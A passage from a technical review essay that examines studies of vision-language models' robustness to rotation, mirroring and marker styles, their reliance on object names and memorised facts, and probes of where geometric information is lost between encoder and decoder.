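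The explanation fits Qwen2-VL even less well. A probe could identify every arrow's direction from the vectors both before and after the network, yet the model was right only 40% to 51% of the time. Its errors on arrows must come mostly from how the decoder used the vectors.

*On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (Anis, Ali and Sarfraz, 2025) looked for the problem in the encoders. It tested CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a text and whose encoders many VLMs reuse. The models picked the right description of an alteration, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, from 27 options 2.8% to 3.6% of the time. Guessing would give 3.7%. Another test compared how well a caption that mentioned the alteration matched the altered image and the original. The altered image scored higher only 41% to 47% of the time.

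In a third test, the CLIP models preferred the caption that mentioned the alteration to the plain one for at least 98% of the altered images. This may not mean that they recognised the alteration, because the researchers didn't check whether the models would prefer the same caption for the unaltered image. If so, the models simply favour the longer text.

The encoders may register such changes without having learned the words for them, since captions rarely mention that a picture is on its side. A probe's score of 82.6% on LLaVA-1.5's encoder, a version of CLIP, favours this explanation. Anis and colleagues suggest instead that the encoders have become invariant to such changes at the expense of understanding them, but full invariance would have kept the VLMs' answers stable, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the answers changed.

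### When the right answer turns with the image

Relations between objects are a harder case, because rotating a picture can change them. *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on questions about how objects relate to each other, first with upright images and then with the same images turned 90° clockwise.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
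|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |
| Reefknot, yes or no | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel, yes or no | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent, upright → rotated.*

Accuracy on MMRel drops enormously, but the researchers kept the original answer key. If a picture shows a lamp above a desk, a clockwise quarter turn puts the lamp to the right of the desk. A model that describes the rotated picture literally will say that the lamp is not above the desk, and its answer will be marked wrong. Shin and colleagues reply that people mentally turn such a picture upright before answering. That is a reasonable expectation for a photograph of a room, but the researchers didn't specify in the prompt whether to describe the picture as rotated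 or as upright. Claude's accuracy of 30.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which might happen if it often described the rotated picture literally.

An unchanged score can be just as misleading. DeepSeek-Janus, one of five open models the researchers tested on R-Bench, scored 64.66% on upright images and exactly the same after a quarter turn in either direction. A model that gave the same answer to every question would get the same score at every rotation.

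Saxena and colleagues also kept the original answer key when they mirrored the MMBench images. Flipping the images left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points on average and flipping them top to bottom lowered scores by 10.3, but some of the answers marked wrong must have been right for the mirrored image.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used a language model to separate questions whose answers depend on orientation from those whose answers don't, such as "Is the man wearing a gray suit?". They then rotated the images through a full circle in 30° steps. Answers to the first group changed more often, as they should, but a considerable number in the second group changed too. The changes in the second group are better evidence of a real weakness than any of the drops in MMRel scores.

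### Red circles, blue circles and leaderboards

Changes other than rotation, resizing and shifting can also affect answers. Feng, Lian and colleagues (*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, 2025) studied tests that mark points on an image and ask, for example, which is closer to the camera. They varied the colour, shape, size and labels of the markers across 16 styles while keeping the images and questions the same. Accuracy changed by up to 21%.

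On depth questions from the BLINK benchmark, replacing the usual circles with squares lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 76.5% to 63.5%, moving it from fourth to eighth among nine models, but raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 77.7% to 84.7%. Larger labels put InternVL3-8B in third place, ahead of Gemini. All the scores are multiples of 1/85, so the test apparently had 85 questions, and InternVL's rise to third came from one extra correct answer. With so few questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

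Feng and colleagues therefore built a larger set with 35,088 marked images. Most marker styles still made a statistically significant difference to at least one of the nine models. Chance would produce some of these results, because nine independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% probability (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one false alarm. But chance is a poor explanation for the largest effects. With smaller labels, Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B scored more than 10 points lower on a task that required matching parts of two objects.

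A study of rotation needs to compare it with a change that alters the pixels but not the geometry. *VLM-RobustBench* includes one, heavy JPEG compression, which lowered MMBench scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL family and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 family. Mirroring lowered them far more, so its effect doesn't come from a general sensitivity to altered pixels. The comparison might differ on finer tasks. Feng and colleagues found that even mild compression changed the models' ranking on BLINK's depth questions, though it hardly affected their ranking on MME, a broader benchmark.

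### Which remedies help?

The most effective remedy is to turn the picture upright before the VLM receives it. Shin and colleagues used a small separate program to detect orientation, and it was right more than 99% of the time on images they had turned by 90° or 270°.

| GPT-5.1 on Reefknot | Upright | Rotated | Rotated, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Yes or no | 76.6 | 73.0 | 76.1 |

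*Accuracy in per cent. The last column combines the paper's separate scores for two kinds of question, in the proportions implied by its upright scores.*

The correction recovers nearly all of the lost performance, although Shin and colleagues describe the improvement as partial. Such a strong recovery is unsurprising, since undoing a quarter turn restores the original pixels. As with the voting procedure for RotBench, a program handles the geometry, leaving the VLM a task it could already do. Telling GPT-5.1 in the prompt that the image had been rotated barely helped, so it apparently couldn't make the same correction itself.

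Cleaning up noisy images had smaller effects. On MMRel, blur, noise and similar damage lowered GPT-5.1's score by 2.5 to 4.3 points, and restoration software reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 2.2 points. The paper reports much larger losses on R-Bench, of 9 to 12 points, but it seems to have mistakenly measured them from MMRel's undamaged score of 89.83% instead of R-Bench's own 80.15%. Measured from R-Bench's score, three of the four kinds of damage caused no loss and the fourth lowered the score by about two points.

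Written reasoning didn't make the models more robust to image changes. Averaged over all 133 changes that Saxena and colleagues tested, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points on MMBench when it answered directly and 3.2 when told to think step by step. A version trained to reason at length lost 3.0.

Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on varied images, and report "limited improvement" but give no figure. They conclude that the weakness lies in the architecture, not the data. But they also suggest that they had too few examples. If so, the experiment can't show whether the architecture or the data is responsible.

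Unstable answers can at least help predict errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which images produced stable answers from small open models and used this to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At 92% precision, the method identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence.

### Is the sensitivity a sign of memory?

Most training photographs are probably upright, with the subject near the middle. If models rely on resemblance to those photographs, they should do worst on images with unusual orientations or positions. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this may explain the errors on tilted images, and some of their results fit. A 30° tilt changed two to three times as many of Phi-3.5-Vision's and InternVL's answers as a small shift did. Tilting scanned documents, which are nearly always upright, changed 13% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about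 them, while shifting them changed 7%.

Other results don't fit the idea that models depend on familiar images. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changed GPT-4o's answers as often as a 30° tilt did, even though the shifted photograph looks as familiar as the original. The way the encoder cuts up the image explains those changes more naturally than unfamiliarity does. Fan and colleagues also found the best accuracy near the edges of the image, whereas models that depended on having seen centred objects should be most accurate in the middle.

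Changing what a picture shows gives better evidence of memorisation than changing its orientation or position. Fan and colleagues replaced letters in familiar words and asked models to read them. In one example, a model read "pub:l:c priva7e" as "public private". The text was upright, so rotation can't explain why the model gave the usual words instead of the altered ones in the image.

A model could do much better on upright pictures because it learned a shortcut, rather than because it memorised its training pictures. For example, it might recognise any new dog, but only when the dog is upright. To measure how much the training data matter, researchers could train one copy of a model on upright pictures and another on the same pictures at random angles, then compare how many answers change under rotation. None of these studies did this.

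## Do models compare shapes or match names?

Suppose a model sees photographs of two bicycles, with a pedal marked in the first, and has to find the matching part in the second. It could compare the shapes of the parts, or it could label the marked part "pedal" and look for another pedal. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, argue that VLMs rely heavily on the second method. They hypothesise that a model that can name a thing skips the visual comparison and uses the name to find the match, while a model that has no name for it uses a description instead, which is often vague or wrong.

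If this hypothesis is right, giving an unfamiliar shape a name should make it easier to match, even if the name is meaningless. A general explanation based on familiarity does not predict this.

### Pedals and unnamed joints

Shahgir and colleagues first tested models on SPair-71k, a collection of photo pairs in which people marked corresponding points on objects such as bicycles, cars and sheep. The model sees a reference point in one photo and picks the corresponding point from four options in the other. The researchers sorted the reference points by hand into 11,362 with a well-known name, such as "pedal", and 11,792 without one, such as the place where two tubes of a bicycle frame meet.

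They collected answers in two ways. In one, they began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so that it had to give a letter at once. In the other, they asked it to think step by step first (*chain-of-thought* prompting). They also compared the language decoder's vectors for a small square around each point and chose the option most similar to the reference, without using the model's own answer.

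| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Comparison of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 36.6 / 32.4 | 57.4 / 42.2 | 68.7 / 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.8 / 40.3 | 65.3 / 47.9 | 68.6 / 61.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.3 / 28.2 | 46.7 / 34.4 | 56.7 / 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.2 / 27.5 | 35.9 / 28.4 | 39.4 / 33.5 |

*Accuracy on named / unnamed points, in per cent. Guessing would give 25%.*

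Every model did better on named points, and chain of thought widened the gap. Qwen3-VL-2B's written reasoning suggests why. The model called a point on an aircraft the nose cone, found the option it also called the nose cone, and answered correctly. For a point on a car, it described two of the four options as the top of the rear window and chose the wrong one, which was at the bottom of the window.

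Missing names may not account for the whole gap, because the unnamed points also seem to be harder. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 13.5 points lower on unnamed points with direct answers and 17.4 points lower with chain of thought. It was also 7 points lower when the researchers compared vectors, which doesn't require the model to name anything. For InternVL3.5-8B, the gap was hardly larger with direct answers (6.1 points) than with vectors (5.6). A pedal has a distinctive look as well as a name, while a joint between two tubes looks much like the frame's other joints.

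### Stars, squiggles and faces

Photographs differ in many ways at once, so Shahgir and colleagues also made simpler tests. In one, the model is given two images of four shapes each and has to find the shape in the second that matches a marked shape in the first. The known shapes are ten common ones, such as stars and circles, and the unknown shapes are *squiggles*, smooth curves that a program draws through random points.

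The other test uses the faces of several East Asian male celebrities and computer-generated faces of people who don't exist. The researchers took one photograph of each celebrity and had Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 make four new pictures of each person, real or invented. They counted a celebrity as known to a model if the model named him in at least one of the four pictures.

| Model | Shapes, direct | Shapes, chain of thought | Faces, direct | Faces, chain of thought |
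|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.1 / 29.0 | 97.3 / 27.3 | 77.1 / 41.1 | 59.2 / 37.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.5 / 48.4 | 99.4 / 40.0 | 84.2 / 56.9 | 83.2 / 55.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.7 / 57.1 | 99.9 / 37.7 | 83.9 / 65.7 | 85.2 / 63.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.7 / 40.2 | 91.8 / 42.9 | 50.4 / 36.5 | 48.6 / 34.2 |

*Accuracy on known / unknown items, in per cent. Guessing would give 25%.*

The results for known shapes fit the hypothesis well. Qwen3-VL-2B nearly doubled its score when it could write down the names. On squiggles, chain of thought lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 19.4 points, which the researchers attribute to invented descriptions that misled the model. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B described the marked squiggle as having a "roof-like" top and picked the wrong option because that option seemed to have one too.

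But the harm was not general. Chain of thought also lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on squiggles by 8.4 points, but it raised Gemma-3-12B's by 2.7. Several other models scored so close to 25% on squiggles that their accuracy had little room to fall.

Squiggles are also harder to tell apart than a star and a circle. The faces should be a fairer comparison, but they support the hypothesis less clearly. Writing should help a model that matches celebrities by name, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on known faces from 77.1% to 59.2% and made little difference to the larger Qwen models. One possible reason is that a face counted as known if the model recognised the celebrity in just one of four pictures, so the model may often have written the wrong name.

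Qwen3-VL-8B scored 18.2 points higher on known faces than on unknown ones in direct answers, and 18.7 points higher in the comparison of vectors. The model could therefore do worse on unknown faces because it has more trouble telling them apart, and lacking a name may not lower its score further when it answers. The image generator may also have contributed to the gap. It has probably learned Jackie Chan's face from many photographs, so its four pictures of him may resemble one another more than four pictures based on a single image of a stranger.

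The researchers also asked models to match paintings by style. With chain of thought, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0% when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it couldn't. But the answer key counts two paintings as the same style if they have the same painter, so naming the painter is a legitimate way to answer. Gemma-3-4B's answers were no more accurate when it could identify the painters.

### A challenge from matched shapes

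*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) ran a similar shape test with nameable shapes that matched the squiggles in size and line thickness. Qwen3-VL-8B was still more accurate on the nameable shapes, getting 63% right compared with 41% of the squiggles. Zhang then trained a classifier to predict the correct option from the model's internal vector at the point where it begins its answer. The classifier did better than the model on both kinds of shape, by margins that differed by only 1.8 points.

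This result contradicts part of the hypothesis. Shahgir and colleagues argue that models fail to use what they perceive because they lack names for it. If so, Qwen3-VL-8B should have left much less information unused when the shapes had names.

Zhang also tested the two steps that name matching requires. Qwen3-VL-8B could always find the letter next to a shape when given the shape's name. Given how often it named the marked shape correctly, the two steps together should work about 82% of the time. It scored only 63% on the full task, so it apparently didn't combine the steps reliably when it had to answer immediately. The same model scored 99.7% on known shapes in Shahgir and colleagues' test, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different pictures and answer formats.

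### Reading words from visual tokens

A one-letter answer doesn't show whether the model used a name, so Shahgir and colleagues looked for names inside the language decoder with a method called the *logit lens*.

The decoder passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts it. After the last layer, the decoder scores every entry w in its vocabulary by multiplying the vector h by a stored vector u for that entry:

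score(w) = u_w · h.

Normally these scores determine the next word of the answer. The logit lens applies the same calculation to vectors from earlier layers, and to visual tokens that never produce text. The top-scoring word roughly indicates what the vector represents at that layer.

For a visual token on a star, the lens gave unrelated words such as "and" and "from" through roughly the first 30 layers of Gemma-3-12B. Over the next few layers it gave "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed", then "star" around layer 34, and later "five", presumably for the five points. For a token on the face of the singer Jungkook, it gave his name and then "BTS", the name of his band. For a token on a squiggle, it gave "legs".

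To measure this across many images, the researchers collected the top words for all the tokens on each shape and calculated the *Jaccard distance* between the sets for two shapes:

D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no words. Suppose a star gives {star, pointed, red} and a circle gives {circle, round, red}. They share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. Two squiggles that give {line, legs, black} and {line, tangle, black} share two of four, so the distance is 0.5.

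From the fourth layer onwards, known shapes and faces had higher average distances than unknown ones in both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, so the models represent known things in ways that correspond to more distinct words. But the models may not use those words to compare images. A star and a circle look very different, so their vectors would probably differ and yield different words even if the model compared only their shapes. The lens also matches vectors to words with a calculation that the model learned only for its last layer, which makes the results from early layers hard to interpret.

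### Teaching models made-up names

A better test is to teach a model names for the shapes and see whether its matching improves. Shahgir and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B to name squiggles, using three sets of ten names. The training questions included "What is this shape called?", "Is this a cup?" and "Which object is the arrow, A or B?". Each question used a single image with at most two squiggles, so the training never involved matching shapes across two images.

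| Names taught | Examples | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 0QK2Z2, 5F1FT3 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | John, Mary | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary objects | cup, brick | 86.0 | 50.5 |

*Accuracy at matching squiggles across two images with direct answers, in per cent.*

All six finetuned models improved, even those that had learned meaningless strings. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for the hypothesis, because the change came from training, not from choosing easier pictures. The written reasoning also changed as predicted. After learning the ordinary names, Qwen3-VL-2B called both the marked squiggle and option D a stack of bricks, and chose D.

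The type of name that helped most differed between the models. Ordinary words worked best for Qwen3-VL-2B, and the types of name that gave it higher accuracy also gave more distinct word sets in its logit lens. For Gemma-3-4B, random strings worked best and human names worst. The researchers suggest that name length may matter, since an ordinary word takes one token on average and a random string almost five. Length alone can't explain both results, because the shortest names worked best in one model and the longest in the other.

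Names may not account for all of the gain either. The models saw the same squiggles many times during training, and learning to name them required learning to tell them apart. Shahgir and colleagues report in their appendix that comparing the squiggles' vectors also became more accurate after training. A finetuned model could therefore be matching more distinct visual representations when it answers directly, even though it matches names when it writes before answering. The "A or B" questions also gave the model practice in linking shapes to letters, which the matching test requires.

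Two controls would help to separate these explanations. One is to train a copy of the model on the same pictures and questions, but with the names shuffled at random each time, so that it gets the same practice with the squiggles and letters without learning any usable names. The other is to test the name-trained models on squiggles they were not trained on. If the gain comes from names, it should mostly disappear on the new ones.

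Names are in any case not the only way to succeed, because Qwen3-VL-2B reached 98.7% on new squiggles after training directly on shape matching.

### Describing sketches improves rotation matching

Qiu and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had missed most rotated pictures in their main tests. They finetuned it with LoRA on 3,729 PACS sketches, none of them from the test set. The prompt was "Describe the image", and the answers were sentences such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." The training included no rotated pictures and no questions about rotation. They froze the vision encoder, so only the language decoder could change.

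On 200 other sketches, the true positive rate for rotation rose from 12.72% to 81.50%, while the true negative rate stayed at 100%. The true positive rate for shrunken sketches, which was already high, rose from 86.62% to 93.75%. (The 12.72% is itself higher than the 4.50% and 6.73% that the paper reports elsewhere for the same model on rotated sketches. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is small next to the improvement.)

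Qiu and colleagues conclude that the encoder already preserved the geometry and that learning to describe sketches gave the decoder access to it. The encoder was frozen, so the improvement came from the decoder, but the decoder didn't necessarily begin to use geometry. Every training answer named an object, so the model may have learned to name both pictures and answer "Yes" when the names agree.

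The different pairs could help decide between these readings. The sketches show seven kinds of object, so if the researchers chose the second picture in each different pair at random, about one pair in seven would show two objects of the same kind, such as two different dogs. A model that only matched names would wrongly label those pairs as the same, giving a true negative rate of about 86%. The actual rate of 100% would then rule out pure name matching. But if the second picture always showed a different kind of object, name matching would also score 100%. The paper describes the second picture only as "a different image", so it is unclear how the researchers chose it.

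Another problem with the name-matching explanation is that the same model could already name the object in nearly all the rotated sketches before finetuning. So the finetuning can't have taught the model names it lacked, though it may have made the model more likely to use them.

A third explanation is that the training weakened the model's tendency to answer "No". The forced-choice question had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers about printed letters, with no training and no false matches. Describing sketches might have shifted the smaller model's threshold for answering "Yes" in the same way. The sensitivity measure d′ can't settle this, because the smaller model made no false matches before or after finetuning.

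The experiment has no controls that would distinguish the three explanations. Training a copy of the model on sketches with uninformative answers, such as "The image shows a drawing", would test whether the names mattered. Training another copy to describe photographs would test whether the sketches mattered. Giving the original model the forced-choice question on the same pairs would show how much of the gain a new prompt alone could produce.

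Training and testing also used the same visual domain and the same seven kinds of object, so it is unknown whether the gain extends to others. Omniglot would be a useful next test because descriptions of dogs and guitars don't include names for its Glagolitic letters. An improvement there would be evidence against name matching, though it could still come from a shift in the decision threshold.

Qiu and colleagues cite the name-teaching experiment by Shahgir and colleagues as support for their conclusion, but Shahgir and colleagues interpret the result in nearly the opposite way. They think a learned name lets the model avoid comparing the shapes.

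### When a remembered fact overrides the image

Names can also lead a model to an answer that the image contradicts. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of familiar things and asked five models from 2025 neutral counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?". They added a leg to animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. People reviewed the generated pictures and rejected unclear ones.

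Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered versions, they usually gave the answer that would have been right for the original.

| Subject | Typical alteration | Correct | Answer for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A fifth leg on a puma | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13 | 92.98 |
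| Flags | One star or stripe too many or too few | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column too many or too few | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Circles that really do differ in size | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

*Share of answers, in per cent, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the answer that the original, or the pattern around the cell, would suggest.*

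The illusion row includes unaltered illusions, for which the textbook answer is correct. Accuracy on the altered ones alone was 23.74%, and using that figure would lower the overall average to about 13%. The patterned grids don't test memory, because the researchers invented them. A model that gets one wrong by following the surrounding cells is completing a pattern within the image.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models knew the facts, but not that they could count. A model that recited "three stripes" without looking would also have scored 100%. The researchers therefore ran several further checks:

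- Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 4.49 points.
- Telling models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the image raised it by only 1.87 points.
- Removing the background, or changing it to hide the familiar subject, raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of remembered answers from 75.70% to 35.12%.

The first result is good evidence that recall causes errors, since adding the name didn't change the stripes or legs. The third is harder to interpret because cropping the animal pictures to the lower half of the body hid most of the animal but also made the legs easier to count.

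In a separate experiment, Vo and colleagues examined where the errors arise in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. A linear probe on the vision encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model scored 49.71%, about chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

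A control with plain rectangles suggests that recall is only part of the problem. LLaVA-OneVision scored 65.52% when asked whether a picture showed four or five rectangles, a question with no well-known answer to recall, so it was evidently poor at counting to begin with. Cropping the animals to their legs suggests the same. The model gave the memorised answer less often (78.30%), but its accuracy fell to 41.95%.

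Models with better counting methods gave remembered answers less often. Three open models trained to point at objects in an image averaged 36.02% accuracy over the seven subjects, and 56.35% on the animals. GPT-5 averaged 30.72%, with 84.72% on chess pieces but 4.76% on animals. Size alone didn't help in the Qwen2.5-VL family, where the 72B model gave remembered answers more often than the 7B model (67.94% against 52.56%).

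### Why a name is different from a fact

The models tested by Vo and colleagues and the models that match names both depend on familiar content. A model that recalls a fact recognises an Adidas shoe and answers "three stripes" from its training, without using the stripes in the image. A model that matches names gets both names from the images it is given, so its answer still depends on what they show, but only on the part that a name captures.

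| Task | Inspects the shapes | Matches names | Recalls a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the copy of a star among other common shapes | right | right | no relevant fact |
| Find the copy of an unnamed squiggle | right | guesses | no relevant fact |
| Decide whether pictures of two different dogs are copies | right | wrong | no relevant fact |
| Count the legs of a five-legged dog | right | no names to match | wrong |

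*What idealised models would do if they used only one method.*

Name matching is often sound. If a model has to match a star and the four options are a star, a circle, a square and a triangle, looking for the option called "star" is the correct way to answer, and a person might do the same. It counts as a shortcut because it fails when two things share a name or have none. Recalling a fact, by contrast, fails when a familiar thing has changed.

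Recall and name-matching therefore require different tests. Altered pictures like those of Vo and colleagues can reveal recall, but a model that matches names could still pass a matching task that uses them, because it could call both copies of a five-legged dog "dog". Detecting name-matching requires wrong options that share the right option's name, such as a different dog in the same pose or a mirror image of the right one.

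## Is the geometric information missing, or present and unused?

A VLM might match names because its vision encoder discards the curves and angles of a letter, which the decoder cannot then recover by reasoning. Or the shapes may reach the decoder but have no effect on the answer. The first problem calls for a better encoder, and the second for training the decoder differently.

A model that fails to match a letter with its rotated copy could go wrong in three places:

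- **The vision encoder.** Its vectors may not contain the shape or the angle.
- **The connecting network.** It may discard the information when it merges and adapts the vectors.
- **The language decoder.** The visual tokens may contain the information, but the decoder may compute its answer without it.

Researchers try to locate the fault by measuring what the vectors contain at each stage. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the encoders preserve geometric information and the decoders fail to use it, but their measurements support only part of that conclusion.

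### How similar are a letter and its rotated copy?

Qiu and colleagues examined four encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images with captions; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and the encoder inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They reduced each image to a single vector and calculated the cosine similarity between each character and its rotated copy. Similarity was high up to about 30° and fell at larger angles. It fell fastest for DINOv2 and stayed relatively high for SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. From this they infer that Qwen's encoder appears to retain rotation invariance, and that the signal disappears once a decoder is attached.

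This inference needs a comparison that the paper doesn't report, which is the similarity between a character and a different character. Omniglot images all show thin black strokes on a white square, so an encoder may give any two of them similar vectors. Here are two invented encoders:

| | Similarity to a rotated copy | Similarity to a different character |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 0.90 | 0.93 |
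| Encoder B | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Encoder A has the higher similarity under rotation but is useless for the task, because it places the wrong character closer than the right one. Encoder B's output changes more when the letter is rotated, but a simple threshold on similarity would separate rotated copies from other characters. DINOv2's steep fall in similarity and SigLIP's high similarity therefore don't show which encoder is stronger. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' finding on RotOutBench that a model's internal vector was close to the one for the rotated image.

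Reducing each image to one vector may also hide details of where each stroke lies, which separate visual tokens could keep.

### What the angle probe can and can't do

The second test used a linear probe. Qiu and colleagues took an Omniglot character I and its copy t(I), rotated by 10°, 20° and so on up to 90°. They joined the encoder's vectors for the two images end to end and trained a linear classifier to name the angle. For each angle k, the classifier computes

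score_k = a_k · f(I) + b_k · f(t(I)) + c_k,

where f is the encoder and a_k, b_k and c_k are learned numbers. The angle with the highest score is the prediction. The researchers used 60% of the data for training and report accuracy on scripts that were not in the training data.

| Encoder | 10° | 40° | 50° | 90° | All nine angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 99.7 | 93.3 |
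| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 99.8 | 83.3 |
| CLIP | 91.3 | 69.8 | 68.1 | 99.1 | 83.1 |
| SigLIP | 86.5 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 78.3 |

*Probe accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 11.1%.*

The encoders respond to rotation in a regular way. DINOv2, whose similarity fell fastest, also gave the best probe results. This makes sense because a vector that stayed the same at every angle would contain no information about the angle. The probe results are therefore evidence of equivariance, while high similarity would at best be evidence of invariance.

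Qiu and colleagues contrast the 83.3% for Qwen's encoder with the full model's 50.7% accuracy on rotated Omniglot characters. But the model had to decide whether the second image was a copy at all, and every pair given to the probe was a true copy. A probe of this form couldn't have made that decision reliably even with a perfect encoder. It adds a number for the first image, g, to a number for the second, h, and never combines the two images in any other way. Take two characters A and B with rotated copies A′ and B′. The scores of the two matching pairs add up to

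[g(A) + h(A′)] + [g(B) + h(B′)],

and the scores of the two different pairs add up to

[g(A) + h(B′)] + [g(B) + h(A′)].

These totals are equal. The probe therefore can't put both matching pairs above a threshold and both different pairs below it.

The probe may not need the first image. Many scripts have mostly upright or level strokes, so the angle of a tilted character can be judged from the rotated image alone. Rotating by anything other than a quarter turn also makes the software recalculate the pixels, which slightly alters the edges and could provide another clue. The near-perfect scores at 90°, where the pixels stay intact, would fit that explanation. Training a second probe on only the rotated image would show how much of the accuracy comes from such clues.

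### A VLM built on one of the tested encoders

To connect the encoder results to a full model, Qiu and colleagues tested Idefics2, a VLM that uses SigLIP as its vision encoder. They describe the encoder as frozen during the VLM's training. Idefics2 scored between 49.6% and 66.4% on eight sets of characters, where guessing would give 50%. On Tengwar, it accepted 99.3% of the matching pairs as matches, but also all of the different pairs.

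Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to how the decoder uses the vectors. Their test can't establish this, because they never checked whether SigLIP's vectors distinguish a rotated copy from another character. If the vectors don't, the fault lies in the encoder. The test also doesn't distinguish a failure in the decoder from one in the network that connects it to SigLIP.

Idefics2 also has a strong response bias, but towards "Yes", whereas the Qwen models tend to answer "No". Measured with d′, which corrects for this bias, its sensitivity was about 1.0 on Braille, the best of the eight sets, and only about 0.45 on Times New Roman. This is unexpected, because a model that relied on familiar letters should have done better on print.

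### Getting the answer directly from the encoder

A fairer comparison tests the encoder and the VLM on the same questions. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this with VLMs whose encoders had stayed frozen during training. They used no trained probe on five of the six tasks. For example, to match a marked point with one of four in another photograph, they chose the point with the most similar encoder vector, much as Shahgir and colleagues later did with decoder vectors. For the sixth task, which tested depth, they trained a network to estimate distances from the vectors.

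They also asked each VLM the same questions in words, once with the real image and once with a blank one.

| Task | DINOv2 | CLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of two similar objects | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 25 |
| Match points in two pictures of one scene | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 25 |
| Choose the closer object | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 50 |
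| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 25 |
| Match painting styles | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 50 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 25–33 |

*Accuracy in per cent: direct readout / VLM with the image / VLM with a blank image.*

The second task is the closest to SERGE's, since the two pictures can differ in viewpoint as well as lighting. The direct readout found the right point 81.9% of the time with DINOv2, but the VLM built on the same encoder did worse than guessing. On several tasks the image made almost no difference to the VLM's accuracy. Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model.

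SigLIP's readout scored only 24.8% at matching parts by function, which is no better than guessing, although Fu and colleagues write that the encoders perform well above chance on every task.

Because the readouts for five of the tasks needed no training, they can't have learned the answers from examples. But the researchers supplied much of the solution by giving their program the locations of the five marked points and the vectors to compare. The VLM had to find the marks in the picture, compare the right places and give a letter. Feng and colleagues' experiments with markers showed how much finding the marks can matter.

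Fu and colleagues' finetuning results also suggest that finding the marks was part of the difficulty. They trained the encoder, the connecting network and the decoder separately, and training the decoder raised accuracy most on most tasks. Afterwards the decoder gave more attention to the marked points, which it hadn't consistently done before. Training the decoder also reduced its preference for certain letters. They measured this preference with the *total variation distance* between the model's answers and the answer key,

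TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

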